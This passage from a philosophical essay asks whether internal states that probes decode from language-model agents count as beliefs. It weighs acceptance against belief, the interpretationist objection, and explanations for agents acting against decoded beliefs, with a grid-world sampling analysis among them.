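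A claim that a system accepts without believing can still guide what the system does, apply across many subjects and be consistent with other claims, so it could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. Beliefs differ in that they respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change. Friedman and Duede argue that to tell acceptance from belief, researchers have to vary both the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does.

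They support this with a case from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find objects in the dark. Biologists had studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realized that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey affect only a small area. They then applied small, local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Without observing the behaviour, they wouldn't have known which signals to test.

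The argument is a good objection to relying on a probe alone, but a weaker one to probes in general, because researchers can use a probe in all the situations that Friedman and Duede recommend. If the probe's reading for "the client is innocent" changed when the stakes changed but the evidence didn't, that would be a reason to think the state was an acceptance. Friedman and Duede don't claim that internal methods are worthless, and they concede that an agent's behaviour may not match its beliefs.

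*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an old objection to interpretationism, that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour equally well. An agent that stays beside a door may want to leave but believe the door is locked, or it may believe the door is open and want to stay. If researchers could decode a state representing the door and show that changing it altered what the agent did, they would have a reason to prefer one interpretation.

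### Other reasons for acting against a belief

People often fail to act on what they believe, and we don't usually conclude that they never believed it. So when a model's actions don't match a decoded state, someone can still argue that the state is a belief and that something else caused the mismatch. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. On that account, a single action can't count against a belief until we know something about the agent's desires and other beliefs.

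The agent's values may differ from those researchers assume. Someone who leaves his umbrella at home may expect rain but like singing in it, and an agent that walks past a key may know where it is but be trying to do something else. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a new goal in the prompt. If its moves then change as the decoded belief predicts, the belief is probably guiding them.

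Another state may also override the belief. Someone who knows that a colleague has moved offices may still walk to the old one out of habit. Orgad and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind when they suggest that likely text overrides true text. If they are right, weakening the model's tendency towards likely text should make it give the answer that the probe scores highest.

Finally, an agent can go wrong when it carries out a decision, but this doesn't explain the bad moves in the grid world. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. At the setting used in the grid world (a temperature of 0.7), a model that gave two moves probabilities of 80% and 20% before the adjustment would still pick the less likely one about 12% of the time. But in all 1,276 decisions that Okcu and colleagues followed through the reasoning, the agent made the move that the model preferred at the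 last point they tested, so whatever went wrong had already happened by then.

Researchers could use this reply to explain away any mismatch between decoded beliefs and actions. If an agent doesn't act on a decoded belief, they can always suppose that it had an unusual goal or a competing habit. These explanations are useful only if researchers test them separately, for example by changing the goal or removing the habit. Interpretationists can accept these explanations too, since they look for the best explanation of an agent's behaviour as a whole and can allow for occasional lapses.

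The two sides therefore disagree most about persistent mismatches. If the colleague's friend still went to the old office every day after a year, we would begin to doubt that "I know she's moved" expressed a belief, even if a brain scan showed that he remembered the new address. But he might still send her post to the new address. Researchers would similarly have to check whether a decoded state guides other actions before deciding that it isn't a belief.
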